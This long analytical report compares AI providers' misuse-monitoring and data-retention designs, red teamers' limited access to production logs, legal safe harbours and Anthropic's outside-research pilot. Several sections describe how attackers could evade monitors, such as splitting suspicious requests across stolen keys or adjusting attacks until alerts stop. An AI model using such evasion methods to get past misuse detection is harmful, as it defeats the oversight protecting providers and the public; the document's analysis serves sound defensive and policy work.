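On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored records into the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention, even though Anthropic had called retention essential only weeks earlier. It presumably judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk for a few months. That is compatible with the technical claim, but it suggests that the rule mattered much more for some customers than for others.

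Anthropic's system reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), published on the 24th. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, its AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The 30-day rule still applies to zero-retention organisations unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for an exemption.

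OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers and refers them to a technical white paper. On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of businesses. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the system keeps prompts and responses encrypted inside isolated hardware while the model processes them, so OpenAI can't read them.

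### How each design handles a session

Suppose the payroll developer's session, with its forty rows of bank details, passes through each system. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic or the cloud host stores the session, and classifiers compare it with the firm's other traffic. If they flag it, one of the provider's approved reviewers can open it. On Bedrock, the reviewers work for Amazon. Eligible organisations that use Anthropic directly can add their own encryption keys and a log of when Anthropic's staff gained access.

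A firm that uses OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sets up storage that it controls, and its sessions go there. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI's automated systems read a session alongside related ones, then discard the data and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse they found. The firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

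The firm investigates using its own records. OpenAI can restrict the account without seeing the conversation, but if the firm appeals, it may have to reveal the conversation to show that the restriction was a mistake. A law firm might need its client's permission first.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends sessions to the customer's own storage on a service such as Amazon S3, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer collects it from its storage or has its security software fetch it,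 and its own staff investigate.

Anthropic's staff don't review the flagged conversation. In its September announcement, the company describes alerts to the customer but none to itself, and it describes no appeal procedure. For customers on Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud host runs the safeguards and all the data stays with that host. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud host for storage and data transfers.

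### What a customer-held key protects

An automated reviewer can't find fraud in encrypted records, so even a customer who holds the encryption key has to let the provider's software decrypt them. The customer is then trusting the provider not to change that software, copy the text or inspect the machine's memory during the review.

Confidential computing can reduce the trust required. A processor isolates a program from whoever operates the machine and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the running program. The customer can check the attestation before releasing its key. But software updates, a difficulty Tetali lists, change the program, so someone has to establish that the new version is as safe as the old one. A provider may need to release an urgent update when attackers have found a way around its detector.

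OpenAI uses attested hardware for Private Inference, but it didn't specify in its August announcement whether the reviewer in Private Safety Processing would run on such hardware. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it. A customer can confirm fairly easily that a file is in its own storage, but would find it much harder to confirm that a program on someone else's computer read the file and kept nothing.

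### OpenAI's retention options

OpenAI's documentation describes several arrangements, and their names can be confusing. The table shows what OpenAI keeps in its abuse-monitoring logs under each.

| Option | Customer content in the logs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All, for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Needs approval; features that store data still work |
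| Zero Data Retention | None | Needs approval; also turns off stored responses in the main text services |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | None | The customer must provide storage for automated review |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted content on OpenAI's infrastructure | No human review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff may read it |

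Besides the exception for suspected child abuse images, Zero Data Retention has exceptions unrelated to misuse. OpenAI may store an encrypted form of a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. The response from a background task stays on disk for about ten minutes. If an agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to the data. Some services, including stored files and batch jobs, don't qualify for zero retention.

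OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after giving written notice, and then to keep that customer's content under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"). It can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI could therefore do to selected customers something close to what Anthropic did to all its zero-retention customers in June, although OpenAI staff would not normally read content kept under Private Retention.

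Private Retention may not keep everything either. For some services, the documentation refers to flagged content and a sample of requests. Sampling is a poor way to catch misuse spread across requests that each look innocent. If a system keeps a random 10% of unflagged requests, the chance that it keeps all four of the payroll fraudster's is one in 10,000. If it keeps half, the chance is about 6%. A detector may not need all four, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the sample size, but a customer can't assume that as much misuse can be found with Private Retention as with a complete record.

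### Three meanings of "zero retention"

In everyday use, "zero retention" suggests that nothing is kept after the model answers. The French provider Mistral comes close for simple requests, keeping inputs and outputs only as long as it needs to generate the answer. But a provider can promise this only for its own systems. An answer in Microsoft's *Enable zero data retention* warns customers that it doesn't cover their own application logs, chat histories and stored files. Without any record of the payroll session, nobody can compare it with next week's.

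The phrase can also mean that only the customer stores data. Both companies' new systems can work this way. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic's version still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A firm that chose zero retention to avoid having transcripts must now keep them, and a hacker who breaks into its cloud account may find them. If the firm is careless with the transcripts, its forty employees gain little privacy from the provider storing nothing.

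A weaker promise is that the provider will store conversations but its staff will not read them. OpenAI's Private Retention offers this without using the words "zero retention". It protects the payroll firm from a curious reviewer. It may also protect the firm from someone who breaks into the provider's systems, depending on who holds the encryption keys and whether the intruder can use them.

Customers should therefore decide which risks concern them before comparing products. A bank that mainly wants to keep strangers from reading its clients' information could accept any arrangement that excludes human review. A newspaper protecting a source might want no transcript to exist anywhere, but it would then have to accept weaker detection of misuse.

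### When someone steals the customer's key

Suppose a thief copies the payroll firm's access key and uses it to attack other companies. The existing checks on single requests still run, so the model should refuse any that are openly malicious. The thief therefore splits the attack into ordinary-looking programming tasks. An automated reviewer compares these tasks with the firm's usual traffic, finds code unrelated to payroll, and raises an alert.

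Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems should both handle this case fairly well, because the firm wants to stop the thief and can cancel the key. But someone has to read the alert, and if the attack starts at 6pm on Friday and the firm's only security employee sees the alert at 9am on Monday, the thief will have had 63 hours to use the key. OpenAI also receives a signal, so it could suspend the account over the weekend. Anthropic could do the same under its 30-day rule, and its reviewers could first read the requests to check that the firm hadn't just started a new project.

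The stolen key might also give the thief access to the firm's storage, where they could delete the records or the alert. Under the 30-day rule, a thief with only the firm's credentials can't delete Anthropic's copy. A customer can reduce this danger by using separate credentials for the model and the storage, and by copying alerts to a system that neither set of credentials can change. The provider could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which doesn't contain the conversation but would reveal if someone had altered or removed the record.

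### When the customer is the attacker

Customer-held records work much less well if the customer is a front for hackers. An alert sent only to the customer warns the hackers that they have been detected, and they can then change their approach until the alerts stop.

OpenAI's version is stronger here because OpenAI also gets a signal. But to see the conversations, it would have to ask the hackers to share them or impose Safety Retention, which requires notifying the customer in advance. Hackers whom companies hire to test their defences would gladly explain what they were doing, but criminals would probably just open another account.

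The 30-day rule is the strongest design against a dishonest customer because the provider already has the evidence, its reviewers can read flagged conversations, and it need not alert the customer before closing the account.

How much this advantage matters depends on who qualifies for the private options. Both companies limit them to eligible customers, and a bank that has passed a provider's checks is much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous account with a prepaid card. The thousands of fraudulent accounts behind a distillation campaign would presumably fail those checks and remain under ordinary retention. The remaining danger is an approved company that has a criminal employee or that criminals have bought. If the employee is not on the security team, alerting the company is the right response, because it can look up who was working at the time, which the provider often can't.

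The same is true of a company that builds a product for the public. If one of its 20,000 users is a fraudster, the provider may see only the company's account, but the company knows which user sent each request.

### Who checks the false alarms

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts. Gogia similarly says that OpenAI's design moves the investigative work to the customer without reducing it.

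The burden varies with the size of the customer. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one session in 10,000. A bank whose staff run 50,000 sessions a day would get five false alarms daily, or about two and a half hours' work at 30 minutes each. Its investigators would soon learn to recognise them. The payroll firm, with 200 sessions a day, would get one every 50 days. Whoever receives it may never have seen one before and may not know how seriously to take it.

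Customers have a large advantage over the provider's reviewers because they know what is happening in their own organisation. If a bank has hired a security firm to attack its systems, its staff can clear the alarm in a minute, while an outsider reading the same conversation might well take it for a real attack. But a customer also has reasons to dismiss a valid alarm, particularly if confirming it would mean telling regulators about a breach.

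The detector may also improve more slowly. When the provider's staff review flags, they learn which were wrong and can correct the classifier. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the conversations stored under its new system to train models or classifiers. Customers could still report whether alerts were real or false without sending any text. If they did this for most alerts, the provider would know how often its detector was wrong, but not why.

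### Patterns across customers

Providers have detected some misuse only because they could compare hundreds of unrelated accounts. Both companies cite attacks coordinated across accounts as one reason for the new systems, but neither explains in its announcement whether the automated reviewer can compare conversations from different customers when each customer has its own storage and keys.

An attacker who has stolen keys from three firms could divide the six suspicious requests from the earlier example equally among them, leaving two in each firm's records. Two requests raise the chance that an account is an attacker's from 0.01% to only about 0.25%, far too low to trigger an alert. A reviewer that examines each firm separately will therefore find nothing, even though the six requests together would raise the chance to 61%.

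Providers can still compare metadata. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from account and usage data, which it collects to run its services. Shared payment details, or the same burst of requests at 3am on three accounts, could reveal a connection without anyone reading a prompt. Metadata was important in Anthropic's distillation cases. It would help much less against an attacker using keys stolen from real companies, because the payment details would belong to the victims.

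The provider could also compare weak signals across customers. The reviewer might score each customer's traffic in a dozen categories and send the provider only the scores, including those too low for an alert. If three unrelated firms all showed a small rise in the same unusual category on the same night, the provider could ask them to investigate. But OpenAI promises that only limited signals leave its system, and daily scores in every category would reveal considerably more about a customer than an occasional alert.

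Cloud hosting splits the evidence of misuse among more companies. Amazon runs the safeguards for Claude on Bedrock, and Google runs them on its own managed service. An attacker who uses stolen accounts on both may leave only part of the evidence with each company. Unless the hosts share what they find, no one will see all of it, and Anthropic's public threat reports may come to cover a smaller share of Claude's use.

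### The missing detection rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a detection rate when announcing its system. CX Today quotes Anthropic calling Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but a customer can't tell from that whether the system catches 95% of serious misuse or 30%. Without figures, nobody outside the companies can know how much protection a month of records adds, or how much of it is lost when the provider's staff can't read them.

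Anthropic could answer part of this question with little effort, using traffic it already holds. It could rerun its detector on the misuse cases it has confirmed under the 30-day rule, giving it only one request at a time, then an hour of traffic, a day, a week and the full month. If the detector found 95 of 100 cases with one day's records, the other 29 days would add five. Those five might be the most serious, so the company should also publish their severity. This test can't count attacks that went undetected even with a month of records.

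Comparing the designs directly would require staged attacks. Testers could run the same attacks, including some that use stolen keys and some by dishonest customers, against a design that checks each request on its own, one in which the provider's staff review a month of records, and one in which the customer holds the records. They would report how many attacks each design caught, how quickly someone stopped them, and how many innocent sessions it flagged. In the customer-held design, the alerts would have to go to real security teams who don't know about the exercise, because an alert can help stop an attack only if someone reads it.

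Small differences would take many attacks to detect. If one design catches 75% of attacks and another 80%, testers would need about 1,100 separate attacks on each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference was real. Using identical attacks on both would reduce that number. A difference between 40% and 80% would be obvious after a few dozen attacks.

OpenAI has begun an arrangement that might produce some of these figures. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If that work includes Private Safety Processing, the assessors could measure how many staged attacks it misses that a reviewer with access to the conversations would catch.

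## Why red teams and outside researchers seldom see production traffic

Most people who test AI models get access to little beyond the model itself. They attack it and record its answers, but as far as the public record shows, they seldom read its conversations with real users. The assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026 may get an unusually close view of how the company monitors users.

### Who gets what

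| Tester | Usually given | Production logs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own red team | The model or finished product | Sometimes, at least as selected prompts |
| Contractors and crowdworkers | An interface and instructions | No published sign of it |
| Business customer's red team | The customer's own application | The customer's own, if it keeps them |
| Academics | A public account, open models, public datasets | No, apart from a small pilot |
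| Independent evaluators | An interface, sometimes with filters off, and some documents | Not normally |
| Government institutes | Models, sometimes before release | No published sign of it |

Microsoft's in-house red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that the team starts with what a product can do and where people will use it. It works out what harm could follow, then looks for a way to cause that harm, playing both scammers and ordinary users who hit a fault by accident. The team can do all of this without reading users' conversations. But some in-house testers do use traffic, since OpenAI built its Challenging Prompts from real user messages.

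Contractors get less access. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, in an early project, told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI vets its own network of outside red teamers and chooses their assignments, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year.

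A business customer's red team may have the best access to logs, though only that customer's. The payroll firm could give its testers last month's sessions, including bank details, but the testers wouldn't learn whether the model had made the same mistake at another firm.

Independent evaluators usually get "black-box" access, meaning that they can question a model and read its answers but can't inspect its workings. They often have days instead of weeks, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes three levels of access, and at the highest an evaluator could examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it. It recommends that companies share information including training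 data, deployment settings, internal test results and details of safeguards. An evaluator with all of this could still know very little about how people use the model.

One developer described more generous terms in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outside testers got the model with its safety filters off, and one had it for more than three weeks. To protect the testers' intellectual property, the developer did not log or keep their prompts.

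The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) for makers of general-purpose models also covers models already on the market. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, the models' reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code mentions privacy-preserving logging as one way for companies to monitor their own models, but it does not include logs in what evaluators receive.

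Government researchers have also received models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found vulnerabilities the companies had missed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but no university has that power.

### The barriers

Inside a provider, permission to read a conversation usually depends on the reason for reading it. Anthropic's approved reviewers can open a flagged session to decide whether the user broke the rules. A red teamer looking for new attack ideas has a different reason, which is hard to disguise because every access is logged. Need-to-know rules narrow access further. A red teamer can attack a payroll agent without knowing employees' actual salaries, so a request to see the real session would probably be refused.

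Confidentiality contracts can also keep outsiders from seeing production traffic. Suppose a bank's contract forbids the provider to show its prompts to third parties. Having a contractor sign a non-disclosure agreement doesn't solve this, because the bank never agreed to let the contractor look. Non-disclosure agreements also make these restrictions harder to study. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees on red teams may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching one.

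Providers also have commercial secrets to protect. A competitor could learn from the logs what customers are building, which features they use and where the model does badly. The logs also contain the standing instructions that customers write for the model, which may be most of a small start-up's product. Evaluators often work for several AI companies, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another.

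Each copy of the logs is also another target for thieves. If ten organisations hold copies, and each has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, there is an 18% chance of at least one leak that year. Bringing the researchers to the data would be safer. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and a record of every file opened. They propose these controls for protecting secrets about models, but the same controls would also suit conversations.

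Someone also has to check conversations for identifying details before outsiders see them. At three minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. Software can do much of this, but a person still has to catch the clues it misses. According to Charnock and colleagues, the staff who know how to run safeguards for outside access may not have time to do so.

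Outsiders without logs could hold their own conversations with a model, but terms of service restrict this. The terms require users to follow a usage policy that forbids requests for harmful material, and the provider can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account also ends any other research that depends on it. They argue that researchers may respond to this risk by studying milder attacks, or by waiting to see what happens to someone else first.

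### What red teamers say

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) report interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The interviewees worked for technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects, and more than half had under a year's experience. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release.

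Few of the interviewees had drawn on any research with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers, and another said only the customers of the company's shopping site. One interviewee's four-person team checked a bot that wrote comments on social media posts. Each member monitored a different set of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond those keywords, so a cruel comment that contained none of them could easily get through.

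Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users stay invisible until after deployment. Their study includes a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped to design. There was nothing wrong with its questionnaires, but users often became confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions, so the team shortened them. The users' replies would have revealed a problem that an expert wouldn't have seen by reading the questionnaires.

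Access to logs would not have solved some of the interviewees' other problems. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found a flaw that the developers of a weather-forecasting system couldn't repair, and the team's furious superiors ordered it to stop the attacks. A company that doesn't want to hear about flaws in its systems is unlikely to fix more of them just because the evidence comes from real users.

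*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Nineteen studied single prompts and answers instead of longer conversations. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's API because its research involved generating harmful content.

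Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in a popular collection were rewordings of the same action. Four drew on interactions between people and models, though some of these came from contests and organised sessions. One team got closer to ordinary use by collecting posts from an online forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. It sorted what it found into six kinds of risk.

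There seems to be no published study of whether red teamers can read production logs. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 works on red teaming, but it draws only on public reports, some of which don't describe the testers' instructions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which compares six exercises, notes that industry teams don't disclose all their methods.

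The claim that red teams seldom see production traffic rests on thin evidence, mostly interviewees who describe other data sources and access terms that don't mention logs. It is fairly safe for academics and independent evaluators, who would normally say where their data came from, but much weaker for providers' own teams, some of which may read conversations every day. Researchers could check this cheaply with an anonymous survey asking red teamers at several providers when they last read a real conversation, in what form, and who approved it.

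### What logs would change

A red teamer attacking the payroll agent might start by typing "List everyone's salary." The agent refuses, and the test records a pass. Real sessions could suggest a better test. For example, a manager might ask why two people on the same grade take home different amounts, and the agent might explain that one of them has child support deducted from her wages. That leak depends on an innocent question, a connected database and a model that tends to give full explanations, and few testers would think of that combination without seeing real traffic.

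Testers who work only with the model can't find this kind of flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises much current practice for focusing on models and neglecting how weaknesses appear in the larger systems built around them. Testers can also miss weaknesses that appear in longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English, yet nearly all the people they interviewed tested one turn at a time.

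Logs would also show which attacks people actually use. Academic researchers have put a lot of work into mathematically optimised attacks, which usually require full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple methods often work just as well. They cite a study of 100 web pages that fraudsters had probably altered to fool a phishing detector, mostly with tricks such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo. A red team with access to logs could copy the tricks currently in use, though only those that somebody had noticed.

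Finally, a red team could rank its findings by how much harm they are likely to do. In this invented example, the severity scores are a reviewer's judgement:

| Flaw | Conversations affected per million | Severity | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about a tax deduction | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Reveals a colleague's pay | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Writes malware when the request is in code | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

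Including the frequencies reverses the order, which would otherwise put the malware first and the tax advice last. But the ranking is fragile because attackers copy one another, so past frequency is a much better guide to accidents than to attacks. If someone posts the malware trick on a popular forum and its use rises a hundredfold, its score goes from 100 to 10,000.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

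Some red teamers would object that their job is to find what nobody has done yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined. In one operation, Microsoft's team built an automated system that could talk a victim into a scam, without needing to wait for a criminal to build one first. The team persuaded a language model to act as a scammer, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software.

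Familiarity can also make testers less inventive. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for bugs along the same lines and walk into the defenders' traps. Red teamers who read recent attacks in production traffic may likewise end up writing slight variations on them.

This is a good reason not to base all red teaming on traffic, but a weaker reason to withhold traffic altogether, because red teamers without logs don't necessarily rely on imagination. Nearly half of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees relied on old datasets, which also record past ideas, often repetitive ones. Microsoft's own method begins by considering where people will use a product, and logs are the most direct evidence of that. A provider could also have some red teamers work from traffic and others work without it.

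### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers, and a technical one, under which it would not close or restrict their accounts. Since a fraudster could also claim to be doing research, they suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect, or else offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. This would also reduce favouritism. Researchers had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes.

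In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But someone who gets a chatbot to give racist hiring advice hasn't broken into anything, so it is unclear how far that policy covers AI research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect people who looked for security flaws, but not those who looked for safety flaws in AI.

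Companies were slow to offer outside researchers protection. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their systems, published standard terms that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the terms.

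The terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the payroll firm adopted them, a researcher could test its payroll agent without fear of a lawsuit from the firm, but Anthropic could still close the researcher's account for attacking Claude.

The EU code protects independent evaluators from legal and technical retaliation, as long as they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A company also can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But the companies choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves, and a student with an ordinary account may not qualify.

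None of these arrangements gives anyone a log. They only make it safer for outsiders to produce their own evidence.

### One report to many companies

Outsiders who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know these systems existed, and developers rarely appeared to pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

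After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, the team built a single form to replace this duplicated work. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go no further, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Those reporters get guidance on which authority to contact. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

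Longpre and colleagues developed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and several coordinating bodies. They say several of these organisations have committed to connecting to it. In trials, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Outside researchers who report flaws could get some of the benefit of production logs without having access to them. Suppose a researcher reports that a payroll agent reveals colleagues' deductions. The provider could search its recent traffic for similar cases and reply that it found about 40 in a million sessions. The researcher would learn whether the flaw was rare or common, and no conversation would leave the provider. A reporting form could include a request for this count, though the provider would have to report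 it honestly.

### How to test whether access helps

An experiment could compare red teams that have different amounts of access but test the same product for two weeks on the same budget. One group would get only the product, another would also get summaries of how people use it, and the last would get de-identified conversations from users who had agreed to take part. Independent reviewers would reproduce each flaw and score its severity without knowing which group had found it. They would also search later traffic to see which flaws real users had encountered.

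The reviewers should separately count the serious flaws that nobody had encountered before. If teams with access to conversations found more of the common flaws but fewer of the new ones, the worry that access makes teams less inventive would be justified.

Red teams vary widely in skill, so a small trial of giving them logs could easily mislead. Suppose the average team finds 10 serious flaws, with a standard deviation of 4. Detecting an improvement of 3 flaws with 80% reliability would take about 30 teams in each group. Having every team test two similar products, one with logs and one without, could reduce that to about 16 teams in all if skilled teams tend to do well on both. Half should start with logs and half without, in case reading conversations changes how a team works afterwards.

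A provider may care most about the comparison between summaries and conversations. If summaries helped red teams just as much, the provider could share those without letting the teams read what users wrote. If only the conversations helped, it would have to decide whether finding more flaws justified letting more people read users' conversations.

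## What outsiders can learn without raw logs

Researchers who can't read a provider's logs can ask the provider to run their questions for them, as three research groups did with Anthropic in 2026. Others have found conversations elsewhere, in public datasets, histories that users donated, and records that criminals exposed by mistake.

### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic began working with METR and the labs at Stanford and Oxford in February 2026. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt. Each group wrote its own questions, Anthropic's staff helped phrase them for Clio, and its legal and privacy teams approved the final versions. Claude then answered each group's questions about some 250,000 conversations, and the group received only clusters and counts.

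All the conversations came from people on Free, Pro or Max plans in April and May 2026. Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the payroll developer's session couldn't have been in the sample. Stanford and Oxford studied the chat site, while METR studied Claude Code sessions from people who let Anthropic train on their data. METR's sessions covered a period that included a model release, so that it could compare usage before and after.

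Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed it. Before handing over the results, its staff read every cluster and removed or altered a few, giving a reason each time:

| Group | Clusters removed or altered | Conversations in them |
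|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude the badly phrased question for which Anthropic withdrew every cluster. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and held back those that described how users got around its safeguards. Stanford's paper describes the removed conversations only as ones that broke Anthropic's usage policies, which could lead readers to think the data contain no misuse.

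### What the three groups found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) assesses the stakes of the work people brought to Claude. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 44% were "consequential", meaning the work affected other people or was hard to undo, and another 12% were "high stakes". In its summary, Anthropic says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but this leaves out the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. Consequential and high-stakes work together made up about 37% of all conversations.

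In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. In 18%, Claude worked with little or no human involvement, most often on jobs like making slides or converting documents. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

The findings on "friction" come closest to a measure of failure. Shao and colleagues counted anything that slowed the user down, whether a vague request or a wrong answer, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The model alone caused 39% of these cases and the user alone caused 19%. In the rest, the model misinterpreted a vague request. Hallucination, where a model makes something up, accounted for 8.3% of all friction cases, or about 4% of all conversations.

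The true figure could easily be 2% or 8% instead of 4%. The team checked each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude's labels matched the team's only 56% of the time, so the team rewrote the questions until all the labels matched. A perfect score on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence about other conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

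In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Claude labelled both its own behaviour and the user's feelings from the same text, so some of these links may come from how it labels conversations. For example, if it tends to label both sides of a friendly exchange as warm, its warmth and the user's positive mood will appear linked even when the user was only being polite.

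METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had already used the basic calculation, which divides the estimated time for a task without AI by the estimated time with it. A job that would have taken an hour but took 20 minutes scores 3. In that earlier work, a researcher could read 100 messages to check how the software had labelled them, but in the pilot METR couldn't open any sessions. Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from users giving the newer model different tasks.

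### How independent was it?

The groups were fairly independent in what they asked and concluded. Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy and requested corrections, but says the corrections were to descriptions of how its tool works. The clusters and counts are public, so anyone can reanalyse them.

The groups relied much more on Anthropic for the evidence. Anthropic chose the groups, drew the samples, paid for the runs, used its own model, Claude, to label the conversations and decided which clusters to share. If the samples had been drawn badly, or if Claude's labels had understated its own mistakes, none of the groups could have found out. An outside auditor with access to a few hundred of the conversations could check for both problems.

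The redactions matter little for a study of how people work, but they could ruin a study of misuse. If 10 conversations in a million are seriously harmful, Stanford's sample would have contained two or three of them, and the removed clusters, which held about 10,000 conversations, could have included them all. None of the groups set out to measure misuse, so the pilot hasn't shown whether Anthropic would let outsiders publish an alarming figure about it.

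The pilot was also slow, mainly because of the precautions. The outside studies went through the same legal and privacy review as Anthropic's own research, and staff had to read hundreds of clusters by hand. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic announced the results in August, six months after the pilot began, and still lists the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. It has invited other researchers to register interest but hasn't decided how many studies it can support. At this pace, outsiders could study lasting patterns of use but would learn about a new kind of fraud long after it had spread.

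### WildChat as a substitute

Anyone can download WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT models from users who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Its value depends on whether the failures it contains resemble those in current use. OpenAI could test this because it also has the private traffic.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to forecast their failure rates in ChatGPT after release. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the true rate of a failure was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat forecast would be either about 24 or about 4, and a typical private one either about 18 or about 6.

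The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, or about 16 times in 25, compared with 12 or 13 for a coin toss. An outsider could use WildChat to learn that fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content, but it isn't reliable enough to show whether the latest model has improved.

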